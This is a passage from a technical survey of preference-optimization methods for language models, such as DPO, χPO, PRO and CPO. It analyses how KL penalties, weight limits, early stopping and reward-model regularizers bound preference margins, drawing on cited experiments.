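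*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that developers rarely use forward KL at scale because of its instability and variance. Each sampled response contributes −log π(y), which has no upper bound, so a few responses that the policy has made very unlikely can dominate the estimate.

In reinforcement learning, where both penalties give a finite gap, forward KL allows a much smaller one. For a given reward r, *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) gives the best policy as

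π(y|x) = βπ_ref(y|x)/(Z̃(x) − r(x,y)),

where Z̃(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With two equally likely responses, a reward difference of 1 and β = 0.1, this gives a gap of 3.0, and the policy still writes the worse response about 5% of the time. Under reverse KL the gap is 10 and the share is 0.005%.

### Pessimistic DPO

Fisch and colleagues call the combination of the DPO loss and a forward KL penalty pessimistic DPO. They reason that because the loss is flat at large margins, many reward functions, some of them finite, fit the labels almost as well as the infinite one. They show that adding the penalty is equivalent to taking all the rewards whose DPO loss is close to the minimum and choosing the policy that does best, compared with the reference, under the least favourable of them. Of all the policies that these rewards induce, this policy has the smallest forward KL.

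Their Proposition 5 gives the optimum for one pair when the chosen response's probability is held fixed:

h = log(α − 1)/β, for α > 1.

Here α is β divided by the weight of the penalty on each response. Lowering log π(y_l|x) reduces the DPO loss at the rate βσ(−βh) and increases the penalty at a constant rate, and the optimum is where these rates are equal. This is the same formula as Kruzhilov's for the gap at which training stalls, with the penalty weight in place of the threshold c. The developer can therefore set the gap by choosing the penalty weight, rather than leaving it as an accidental result of the training run.

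The proposition estimates the forward KL from the pair's two responses, assuming both were sampled from the reference. This is why the rejected response gets a substantial pull even if its reference probability is tiny. It also means the result doesn't apply to an estimate from fresh samples, which would almost never include that response. If other models wrote the pairs, as with the OLMo 3 data, the estimated penalty is no longer a forward KL.

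Fisch and colleagues increased the weight of the KL penalty from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² during training. At β = 0.1, these weights would put the target gap at 76 at the start and 29 at the end. Such loose targets may help explain why the penalty alone brought no benefit over distilling a reward model on their summarization data.

### Supervised terms

A common and simpler addition is a supervised term on the chosen responses, −λ log π(y_w|x). This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and it directly opposes likelihood displacement. DPO assigns the same loss to three policies that have the same log-ratio gap but give the chosen response probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.001. With λ = 0.1, the supervised term adds 0.05, 0.12 and 0.69 to their losses, so the first policy now has the lowest total loss.

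The supervised term doesn't limit the gap, however. If the probability of the chosen response stays at 0.6 while that of the rejected one falls from 0.0006 to 10⁻²⁰, the supervised term doesn't change, but the DPO loss falls. With only two possible responses, the term widens the gap, because raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. To stop the divergence, a supervised term must also cover the rejected response, as the estimate in Proposition 5 does.

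An early attempt to make the KL penalty effective used different supervised data. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, argued that neither DPO nor IPO keeps the policy as a whole near the reference, because both losses depend only on the gap. Their method, maximum preference optimization (MPO), maximizes

π(y_w|x)/[π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)]

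and adds a supervised term on the data that originally trained the reference. If the reference matches those data well, this term is the forward KL up to a constant. It needs no samples from the policy and no copy of the reference in memory.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, or a set of maths problems. They then trained it for one epoch on the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless pairs, which are largely unrelated to either task.

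| Accuracy | Before preference training | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% | 86.1% |
| GSM8K | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

IPO lost about as much on the maths tests as DPO did, although it has a finite target gap. Limiting the gap on the training pairs evidently did not protect unrelated skills. MPO preserved them, but it also kept training on HellaSwag and maths data during the preference stage. Its scores on HellaSwag and GSM8K rose, which suggests that the extra training accounts for part of the result. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that MPO can overfit the reference data, and they did not test different penalty weights.

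The supervised term in MPO doesn't bound the gap on a preference pair either, since the rejected response normally isn't in the reference's training data. The preference part has an upper limit of 1, which it reaches only at an infinite gap.

### The χ² penalty

A finite gap doesn't guarantee a good policy, because the reward that determines the gap may be wrong. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL divergence is too weak to protect against such errors. The data contain few examples of responses that the reference rarely produces, so estimates of their reward are unreliable. Yet a KL penalty lets the policy multiply the probability of such a response by a factor that grows exponentially with its estimated reward.

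Suppose the reference writes a particular response once in a thousand attempts, and that response has an estimated reward of 1 while every other response has a reward of 0. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy writes the rare response 96% of the time. If the estimate was a mistake, nearly everything the policy writes is bad.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues add a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (z − 1)² over the reference's responses, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The penalty is quadratic in z, so it strongly discourages large increases in probability. In the same example, the best policy under the combined χ² and KL penalty writes the rare response only 0.9% of the time. In general, the largest possible z grows roughly like 1 + R_max/β instead of exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward.

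The method needs no reinforcement learning, because DPO's change of variables still works. For a penalty that averages some function f(z) over the reference's responses, the best policy satisfies r = βf′(z) plus a constant for each prompt, provided that the penalty keeps every probability above zero. The KL divergence corresponds to f′(z) = log z + 1, which leads to DPO. The χ² divergence corresponds to f′(z) = z − 1 but can push probabilities to exactly zero, so the KL divergence has to stay in the mixture. Apart from constants, the sum of the two derivatives is the link function

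φ(z) = z + log z,

and χ² preference optimization (χPO) replaces the DPO margin with

β[φ(z_w) − φ(z_l)] = β(z_w − z_l + h),

clipped to lie between −2R_max and 2R_max.

The link function doesn't bound the gap on a pair with a unanimous label. As the rejected response's probability goes to zero, z_l goes to zero but h goes to infinity, and the logistic loss keeps falling. Clipping stops this by making the loss flat once the margin reaches 2R_max, so the pair stops widening the gap. With R_max = 1 and a chosen response at its reference probability, this happens at a gap of 19 when β = 0.1 and about 399 when β = 0.005. As with the capped loss and the hinge, nothing pulls the gap back if other pairs widen it further.

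The theory doesn't address divergence, since it assumes that the margins of all the policies under consideration are bounded. Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that χPO's shortfall in reward against any comparison policy shrinks like √(C/n), where n is the number of pairs and C is the comparison policy's average value of z over its own responses. The trained policy's reward is therefore close to that of the best policy that the reference covers well. Guarantees for DPO instead require the data to cover every policy that training might produce.

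They also prove that adding a forward KL penalty to DPO, as Fisch and colleagues do, doesn't always give this guarantee. Their counterexample has two rare responses, one good and one worthless, and a dataset of n pairs contains neither with some constant probability. The true reward and one that mixes up the two responses then fit the data equally well. The policies that these rewards produce also have the same forward KL, so the penalty doesn't favour either. Whatever the value of β, the shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for χPO. With 10,000 pairs, and ignoring constants, these rates give 0.11 and 0.01. The counterexample is artificial, because it allows only two reward functions and breaks the tie in favour of the wrong one, but it shows that a penalty can give a finite optimum without protecting against wrong rewards.

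In a test on TL;DR, they compared win rates after training with three seeds per setting:

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO is far more forgiving of a small β and of long training. But β doesn't mean the same thing in the two methods, so part of the difference at each setting comes from χPO allowing less movement. The best results of the two methods are within the margin of error of each other, and χPO also got worse after four epochs at β = 0.05.

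### Restoring DPO's own regularizer

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, find a regularizer already hidden in the DPO loss. For a single pair with a unanimous label, their decomposition comes down to the identity

−log σ(m) = log 2 − m/2 + K(m),

where K(m) is the KL divergence from a fair coin to a coin that lands heads with probability σ(m). The term −m/2 rewards a wider margin at a constant rate of ½. K(m) penalizes it at the rate σ(m) − ½, which approaches ½ but never gets there. DPO therefore sits exactly on the borderline, and its regularizer is only just too weak to produce a finite optimum.

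Multiplying K(m) by any α above 1 makes the best margin on one pair finite. That margin satisfies σ(m) = ½ + 1/(2α), so α = 1.25 gives σ(m) = 0.9 and a margin of 2.2. This is label smoothing with ε = 0.1 in another form. It still constrains only the difference between the two implicit rewards, so both responses could lose probability together.

Guo and colleagues trace this second problem to the pairs used to compute the regularizer. In the full theoretical loss, the regularizer compares every possible response with every other, and it is zero only when the policy equals the reference. In practice, DPO applies it only to the labelled pairs, although it doesn't use the labels and so needn't be limited to those pairs.

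Comparing all responses is impossible, so Guo and colleagues' method, proximalized preference optimization (PRO), groups everything outside the labelled responses into one "hyper response". Its probability is 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses, which takes almost no computation. A parameter η between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the regularizer gives to the labelled responses, and the hyper response gets the rest. They prove that an optimum exists whenever α is above some threshold, and that for pairwise data α ≥ 1/η² is enough.

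At α = 1/η² the method is equivalent to DPO with extra comparisons in which every labelled response ties with the hyper response. These ties make the best fit finite by Ford's condition, because no group of responses now wins every comparison against the rest. The rejected response never beats the chosen one, but it wins half of its comparisons with the hyper response, which wins half of its comparisons with the chosen one.

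For one pair whose responses are both very unlikely under the reference, the best gap is 10.6 when η = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The chosen response becomes about 200 times as likely as under the reference, and the rejected one becomes less likely by the same factor. With η = 0.9, the best gap is 27.

PRO thus determines the probabilities of both labelled responses, which neither IPO nor label smoothing does, but it doesn't control how probability moves within the hyper response. Guo and colleagues argue that this matters little because the hyper response's total probability is fixed and most of its members start out extremely unlikely. But for long responses that total is very nearly 1, so fixing it constrains little. A model could shift from refusing unsafe requests to complying with them just by moving probability between responses within the hyper response.

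In their experiments, Pythia-6.9B trained with DPO on the Anthropic pairs wrote longer and longer responses as its win rate fell. With PRO, response length and win rate both stayed roughly stable. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, taking the best results over a range of β, PRO scored 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 18.4%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, PRO scored 29.0% and DPO 19.2%. DPO did slightly better on a science test.

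In another experiment, Guo and colleagues separated the effect of the regularizer from that of β. PRO can also learn from single responses labelled good or bad, and they discarded 99% of the good ones before training. The trained model produced repetitive, meaningless text and won 5.6% of comparisons. Raising β tenfold and a hundredfold did not solve the problem, but raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57.2%.

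### When the reference ranks a pair wrongly

All these methods are designed to keep the policy near the reference, even on pairs where the reference makes the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. Suppose the reference favours the rejected response by 50 units of log-probability. The policy must shift by 50 units before it gives the two responses equal probability, and at β = 0.1 DPO's push is by then 75 times weaker than at the start. DPO can therefore stop too early on such a pair, which *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls premature satisfaction. If the reference instead favours the chosen response by 50 units, DPO starts out pushing just as hard and can continue too long, although the policy hardly needs to change.

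Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, find that this affects reinforcement learning as well. The optimal policy in reinforcement learning adds (r_w − r_l)/β to the reference's log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, which may not be enough to reverse a wrong ranking. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1, they calculate that this policy still favours the rejected response on 45.5% of pairs. When labels are unanimous, DPO's optimum is infinite, but it favours the chosen response on every pair.

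The 45.5% figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. The average of (r_w − r_l)/β was only 0.20, so the average reward difference was 0.02. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 73% preference corresponds to a difference of 1. The reference's log-odds had a standard deviation of 46.7. If these are roughly normal, a reward difference of 1 on every pair would still leave about 37% of the rankings wrong. But log-probabilities add up over tokens, so much of this spread probably reflects length. A model can reasonably give a long, good answer a lower probability than a short, poor one, and a method that reverses every such ranking may favour length.

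Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimization (CPO), which subtracts an extra amount from the DPO margin,

γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)],

so that the push lasts longer. The loss is still logistic, so it still has no finite optimum on a unanimous pair. The formula also can't use the probabilities of whole responses, since a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ and their setting of γ = 0.25 would give a margin above 10⁴⁹. The experiments presumably used probabilities on some other scale, such as per-token averages.

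To test the effect of a bad reference, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from part of the data, then used the result as both the reference and the starting point. With responses from 20% of the data, DPO scored 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2 and CPO scored 27.6%. With 40%, the scores were 16.0% and 24.3%. CPO had scored 34.0% with an undamaged reference and the same judge, so its score fell too, although Yang and colleagues describe it as robust. They don't report DPO's score with an undamaged reference under that judge, so the two declines can't be compared.

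### Better references, moving references and none

A stronger reference model ranks fewer pairs wrongly, but *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* points out that premature satisfaction persists on the remaining ones because the loss is unchanged. A stronger reference also doesn't create a finite optimum, since it changes only the fixed offset in each margin.

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that penalizing a weighted average of the reverse KL divergences from several models is equivalent to using one reference, their weighted geometric mean. This reference gives a response a low probability if any one of the models gives it a very low probability. With equal weights, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.000001 from two models combine to about 0.0007 before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

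Some developers update the reference during training, which Fisch and colleagues list as a remedy for DPO's weak regularization. For a unanimous pair, this weakens the regularization further, because replacing the reference with the current policy resets the gap to zero and restores the push to full strength. In the one-pair model of training with β = 0.1, a fixed reference gives a gap of 21.8 at t = 1,000. If the developer instead replaces the reference every 100 units of time, the policy's gap from the original reference is 44 by then. At t = 100,000, the gap is 69 with a fixed reference and about 4,400 with an updated one. Each update restarts the fast early phase, so the gap from the original grows linearly instead of logarithmically.

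Other losses drop the reference altogether. SimPO, for example, uses the response's own log-probability divided by its length as the implicit reward. The push then fades according to how well the policy itself ranks the pair, which removes premature satisfaction, but the loss no longer contains anything that ties the policy to its starting point. Yang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length:

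| Method | Reference in the loss | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| IPO | Yes | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| CPO | Yes | 26.6% | 32.6% |
| SimPO | No | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| ORPO, which includes a supervised term | No | 17.3% | 21.7% |

SimPO, which uses no reference, did at least as well as DPO. The preference part of Jiang and colleagues' method also uses no reference, and it matched DPO's average of 62.0% on 14 benchmarks. In runs of this length, the reference inside the DPO loss seems to contribute little to the quality of the result. IPO, the only method in the table with a finite target gap, did worse than three of the four others. But these benchmarks measure how well a model answers typical requests, so they would miss most of the damage that a tie to the reference is supposed to prevent, such as the loss of mathematical skill in Jiang and colleagues'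 experiments.

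## Limits on weights, representations and training time

A KL penalty acts on the policy's probabilities. Developers can also limit what moves those probabilities: the change in the weights, the size of the hidden vectors, or the number of training steps. In the linear approximation that Sasaki and Sato use, a pair's margin is the inner product Φ_i·Δθ of its feature vector and the change in the weights, so

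|m_i| ≤ ‖Φ_i‖ · ‖Δθ‖.

If the weights stay within a distance R of their starting values, no margin can exceed R times the length of the pair's feature vector. For the two pairs with features (1, 0) and (0, 3), R = 5 limits the margins to 5 and 15. The limit on the gap is R times the length of ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x). It doesn't depend on β, because β multiplies both the margin and the features and so cancels.

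The same inequality also applies to responses that appear in no pair, because log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is approximately ∇log π(y|x)·Δθ. IPO and label smoothing don't limit these responses, since they fix only the difference between the log-ratios of two paired responses. But the inequality's limit can be very loose because long responses tend to have large gradients, and the approximation fails once the weights have moved far enough. In a deep network without normalization, lengthening the weight vector by only a percent or two may double every margin.

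### A penalty on the length of the change

Suppose a developer adds (λ/2)‖Δθ‖² to the DPO loss. The loss never falls below zero and the penalty grows without limit, so every positive λ gives a finite optimum, even for unanimous labels. For one pair with a feature vector of length 1, the optimum satisfies

m(1 + e^m) = 1/λ.

The table compares this with gradient flow on the same pair, which follows e^m + m = t + 1.

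| 1/λ or t | Margin with penalty λ | Margin when training stops at t |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 9.2 |
| 1 million | 11.4 | 13.8 |

The columns look alike because weakening the penalty and training for longer have much the same effect. In *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, Rosset, Zhu and Hastie prove that on separable data, as λ goes to zero, the penalized solution grows without limit and its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. Plain gradient descent without a penalty approaches the same direction.

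The proof works only if the loss shrinks fast enough for the smallest margin to dominate. Take 1,000 pairs and two directions whose smallest margins are 1 and 0.9 per unit of length. At length s, the first direction has a total loss of at most about 1,000 · e^(−s), and the second has at least about e^(−0.9s). The first is certain to have the lower loss once s exceeds 10 log 1,000, or about 69. At shorter lengths, the second can have the lower loss if it gives most pairs larger margins. With a loss of 1/m, where m is the margin, the argument fails because the second direction's worst pair has a loss only 11% higher than the first's at any length.

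Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, prove the connection for a hard limit on the length and for any convex loss that keeps falling towards zero. On separable data, if either gradient descent or the best solution within a growing limit converges to a direction, the other converges to the same direction.

Training with a penalty therefore ends at a point on a path much like the one gradient descent takes. With the two pairs above, the penalized weights at λ = 1/1,000 point along (0.91, 0.41), while gradient flow at t = 1,000 points along (0.92, 0.40). A strong enough penalty helps when some labels are wrong, because it stops the weights before the model starts to rely on whatever faint trait separates the mislabelled pairs.

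### Ordinary weight decay

AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, includes weight decay, which multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient. This pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the penalty on Δθ pulls them towards their values at the start of preference training. Strong decay would erase what the model learned in pretraining. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) raises this objection to ordinary weight decay in fine-tuning and instead decays the weights towards those of the supervised model.

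At the usual settings, weight decay has little effect, whether it pulls the weights towards zero or towards their starting values. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a decay coefficient of 0.01, decay towards zero removes five billionths of a weight per step, or five millionths over 1,000 steps. A typical weight of 0.02 therefore shrinks by 10⁻⁷ over those 1,000 steps, while Adam can move it by up to about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 5,000 times as far. Decay towards the starting weights would be just as weak, lowering a margin of 2 by at most 0.00001. The coefficient would have to be around 200 to reduce the change in the weights by 10% over such a run.

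Many DPO recipes, including those in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), set weight decay to zero. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) uses a fairly strong decay of 0.1, but at its learning rate of 10⁻⁶ this shrinks the weights by only 0.01% in 1,000 steps.

### Low-rank adapters

Many developers don't train all the weights. A low-rank adapter freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, U and V, whose product is added to it, so the model uses W₀ + UV. One of the two starts at zero, so the trained model initially equals the reference. Ordinary weight decay then pulls the model towards the reference, because shrinking U and V shrinks only the change.

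A squared penalty on U and V is not a squared penalty on their product, however. If u and v are single numbers, the smallest value of (u² + v²)/2 for a given product is |uv|, so the penalty grows in proportion to the change rather than to its square. (For matrices, it grows with the sum of the singular values of UV.) For one pair with a margin of f·uv, the optimum is

m = log(f/λ − 1), for f > 2λ,

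and zero for smaller f. Kruzhilov's formula for a stalled run has the same form. With f = 1 and λ = 0.01, the margin is 4.6.

Training gets near this optimum only if it lasts long enough for weight decay to matter. Adapters usually train at higher learning rates, but with a rate of 10⁻⁴ and a decay coefficient of 0.01, weight decay still shrinks each factor by only 0.1% and their product by 0.2% over 1,000 steps.

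An adapter's low rank restricts the directions in which the weights can move, but does not by itself limit the margins. If one of those directions separates the pairs, the model can keep moving along it. Separation is not hard to achieve because an adapter usually has many more parameters than there are pairs. Rank 16 on two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers gives about 8.4 million trainable parameters, for perhaps 100,000 pairs.

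*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) restricts the updates further, to rotating and stretching the existing weights, and trains only 0.015% of the parameters. It reports better results than all the other preference methods it tested. Rotation can't move a weight vector by more than twice the vector's length, but preference training normally needs far less movement than that. Stretching has no such limit. The method also constrains the output logits, so the results don't isolate the effect of the weight constraint.

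### Early stopping and calibration

Under gradient descent, stopping training limits the length of the weight vector. Once the margins are large, exactly when training stops matters little, because training ten times as long adds only about 2.3 to the smallest margins. Adam does not slow down like this. Tang's two runs that differed only in length had margins of 2.83 after 100 steps and 3.93 after 150, while the one-pair equation, starting from 2.83, would predict about 3.3 after 150.

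The clearest theory of what early stopping achieves is in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, by Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025). They assume Gaussian features and labels that follow a logistic model with true weights w*. The labels are noisy, so no weights can predict every new label correctly. But the training data are still separable, because there are at least as many features as training examples. This setting is much like a preference dataset with one label per pair.

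Calibration error here is the average squared difference between the predicted and true probability of a label. With the best stopping time, this error goes to zero as the dataset grows. If gradient descent never stops, the error stays above a positive constant and the expected loss on new data goes to infinity. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the loss and the error rate on new data were both low when training stopped at the right time, and both rose once the model began to fit every training label.

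Early stopping can improve accuracy as well as limit confidence. For one class of problems, any weight vector that fits every training label, whatever the vector's length, has an error rate above the best possible by at least a constant times 1/√(log n), where n is the number of training examples. Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for instance from a thousand examples to a trillion. Early stopping gets close to the best error rate with far fewer examples.

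In the simplest version of the theorem, training stops when the training loss first falls to that of the true weights w*. Just before this point, the distance between the current weights and w* is at most the length of w*, so the weights are at most twice as long as w*. Nobody knows w*, so this describes a perfectly tuned run rather than a usable rule, but it does suggest a rough check. If 80% of people prefer the chosen type of response on every pair, predicting the true probabilities gives an average loss of 0.50. A DPO run starts at 0.69, so a run whose training loss has reached 0.1 has long been fitting noise. In practice, a developer would have to watch the loss on held-out pairs to decide when to stop.

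Wu, Bartlett and colleagues also compare stopping after t steps of size η with training under an L2 penalty of weight λ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss and a small enough η, the stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalized ones, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees. In the one-pair table, the stopped weights are never more than 1.4 times as long.

These results concern plain gradient descent on a linear model and the calibration of predicted preferences. They don't show whether a language model's answers are well calibrated, or which answers its probability shifts to.

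### Easy and hard pairs

Training stops at the same time for every pair, but the model learns them at very different speeds. Under gradient flow, a pair whose feature vector is one tenth as long needs 100 times as much training to reach the same margin. Suppose people prefer the chosen response 90% of the time on both an easy pair, whose feature vector has length f = 1, and a hard pair, with f = 0.1.

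| t | Prediction for the easy pair | Prediction for the hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 90% |

When the model is well calibrated on the easy pair, it has learned almost nothing about the hard one, and by the time it has learned the hard pair, it is far too confident about the easy one. The theorem on early stopping avoids this problem because it averages the error over all examples and assumes that one set of true weights produced the labels. Under that assumption, an example with a short feature vector usually has a true preference near 50%. This is reasonable for two greetings that barely differ, but not for two proofs that differ only in a step that makes one of them invalid.

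In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in separately trained reward models, which use the same logistic loss. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient was larger when the final hidden vectors of the two responses were further apart. Reasoning pairs, where a correct solution may differ from a wrong one by a single mistake, had the closest vectors and the weakest updates. Safety pairs, where one response refuses and the other complies, were much further apart.

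Their remedy divides each pair's loss by the distance between its hidden vectors, relative to a running average. If this distance is proportional to f, the hard pair in the example needs 10 times as much training as the easy one instead of 100 times. Accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models, rose by more than 5% in some settings. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) similarly uses a reward model's scores to strengthen DPO's training signal on pairs with a small score difference and weaken it on pairs with a large one. The paper warns that too much strengthening risks fitting noise in the difficult pairs. Such reweighting changes how fast the margins grow, but a logistic loss with a positive weight still has its optimum at infinity.

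Real pairs also affect one another. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (2024) derives the rate at which each pair's margin changes over a finite number of steps, which depends on the inner products between its features and those of all the other pairs. A hard pair can therefore gain margin from similar easy ones, so the problem is less severe when the data contain many examples of the same distinction.

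### Learning-rate schedules and gradient clipping

Adam moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so the sum of the learning rates limits the total movement. A schedule that rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷ and then falls steadily to zero over 1,000 steps has a sum of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, half that of a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this limits the length of Δθ to about 22. This limit is far tighter than the one from weight decay, but it grows with the number of steps, so stretching the same schedule over 10,000 steps raises it tenfold.

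*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) reports that a relatively low learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁷ with linear decay, made DPO work significantly better in all its experiments. This fits the idea that limiting how far the weights move helps, although a lower rate also makes each step more accurate, which could explain the improvement too.

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient whose length exceeds a threshold, often 1.0, as in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. It protects training from occasional extreme batches but does not stop the margins from diverging. DPO's gradients shrink as the margins grow, so under gradient descent with small steps they eventually stay below the threshold, and clipping no longer has any effect. From then on, training is plain gradient descent, and the theorem of Soudry and colleagues still applies because it holds for any starting point. Under Adam, clipping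 matters even less, because dividing all the gradients by the same factor barely changes the steps.

Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026), in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, study linear models with more features than examples and losses with a reachable minimum, such as the squared error. They prove that gradient descent reaches the same solution with or without clipping, for any batch size, if the steps are small enough. Of the solutions that fit the data exactly, it reaches the one closest to the starting weights. With a simplified version of Adam, they found that the solution depends on the step size. In the linear approximation, the clipping result would apply to IPO, whose targets are finite, but not to DPO.

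### Hidden vectors in reward models

A standard reward model computes its score as r = w·h, where h is the last hidden vector for the prompt and response and w is the weight vector of a final linear layer. The margin is w·(h_w − h_l). It can grow because w gets longer, the two hidden vectors move apart, or their difference turns towards w.

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tracked these quantities in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models. The length of w started near 1 and ended within about 2% of 1. The distance between the hidden vectors grew throughout the epoch, and its spread across pairs grew too. A penalty on the final layer's weights would therefore have done almost nothing to limit this growth, which came from the rest of the network.

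Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization adds to the loss λ times the square of the average reward in a batch, counting chosen and rejected responses together. It was proposed as a penalty on extreme rewards. But rewards of +c and −c average to zero for any c, so the margin between them can grow without limit and incur no penalty. The term constrains only the average reward, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine.

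The paper's gradient for the penalty is proportional to each response's own reward. That is the gradient of the average squared reward, not of the penalty as printed. Penalizing the average squared reward would produce a finite optimum, and at λ = 0.01 the best margin on a unanimous pair would be about 3.9. The experiments tested a real limit on the margin only if they used this version instead of the printed formula.

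The penalty clearly affected an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 80,000 pairs. RM-Bench, the test in the table, groups pairs by how hard it is to tell the better response from the worse.

| Weight of penalty | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
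| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Accuracy on hard pairs rose by 7.9 percentage points and accuracy on easy pairs fell by 6.5, so the overall score hardly changed. The model in the first row is another team's published checkpoint, but the trend also holds among the three models that Hong, Lee and colleagues trained. They consider the hard pairs more important, citing evidence that accuracy on them best predicts how well a policy trained with the reward model performs.

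They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning with each kind of reward model. With the penalty at 0.001, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was only slightly higher, at 9.0% instead of 8.4%, but its answers were 39% shorter.

Their other comparisons suggest that a limit can be too strict. One variant divides the reward difference by √(r_w² + r_l²), which keeps the result from exceeding √2 and the predicted preference from rising above about 80%. This variant did worse than the plain loss in every test. A hinge loss sometimes did better than the plain loss. A variant that adds further pushes on both rewards was consistently less accurate.

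### A prior that excludes certainty

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) remove the infinite optimum by design in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*. Their reward model reads several example preferences before it judges a new pair. It then outputs the mean μ and concentration τ of a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each preference probability between 0 and 1 is. The loss falls as the distribution favours the chosen response more, and includes a penalty of λ times the distribution's KL divergence from a uniform prior.

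If the model could choose μ and τ freely for each pair, the best mean would be

μ = (1 + 1/λ)/(2 + 1/λ).

This is the estimate you get by starting with one imaginary win for each response and then adding 1/λ wins for the chosen one. With λ = 0.1, the chosen response has 11 wins out of 12, which gives a probability of 0.917 and a margin of log 11, about 2.4. Label smoothing with ε = 1/12 has the same optimum, but its pull never exceeds ε, whereas here, for any fixed concentration, the pull back grows without limit as the predicted probability approaches 1.

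The most developed version multiplies the penalty by λ/N, where N is the number of example preferences. With 16 examples and λ = 0.1, the optimal margin rises to about 5.1, so the limit is looser when there is more evidence. The theorem treats each pair separately, so it doesn't determine the margins of a network that uses the same weights for every pair.

To isolate the effect of the prior, they reversed some of the example preferences and checked whether the model reversed its own judgements equally often. The error is the average difference between the share of example preferences they reversed and the share of judgements the model reversed.

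| Training loss | Error with 4 examples | With 16 | With 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Beta distribution, no prior | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Beta distribution, fixed prior | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Beta distribution, prior weighted by 1/N | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The Beta distribution brought no consistent gain without the prior, so the prior accounts for most of the improvement. However, this test measures how well the model follows a mixture of preferences, not whether its stated probabilities are right.

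### Temperature scaling after training

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence after training. It divides every margin or logit by a single number T, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out data. If a model ranks 90% of new pairs correctly but all its margins have grown to 10, T = 4.5 reduces them to 2.2, which gives a confidence of about 90% and matches its accuracy. A developer can therefore undo the effect of overly large weights on predicted preferences with little computation.

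However, a single temperature can't correct different errors on different pairs. In the example with an easy and a hard pair, the predictions at t = 1,000 are 99.9% and 90%, and both should be 90%. A temperature of about 3.1 corrects the easy pair but lowers the prediction for the hard one to 67%.

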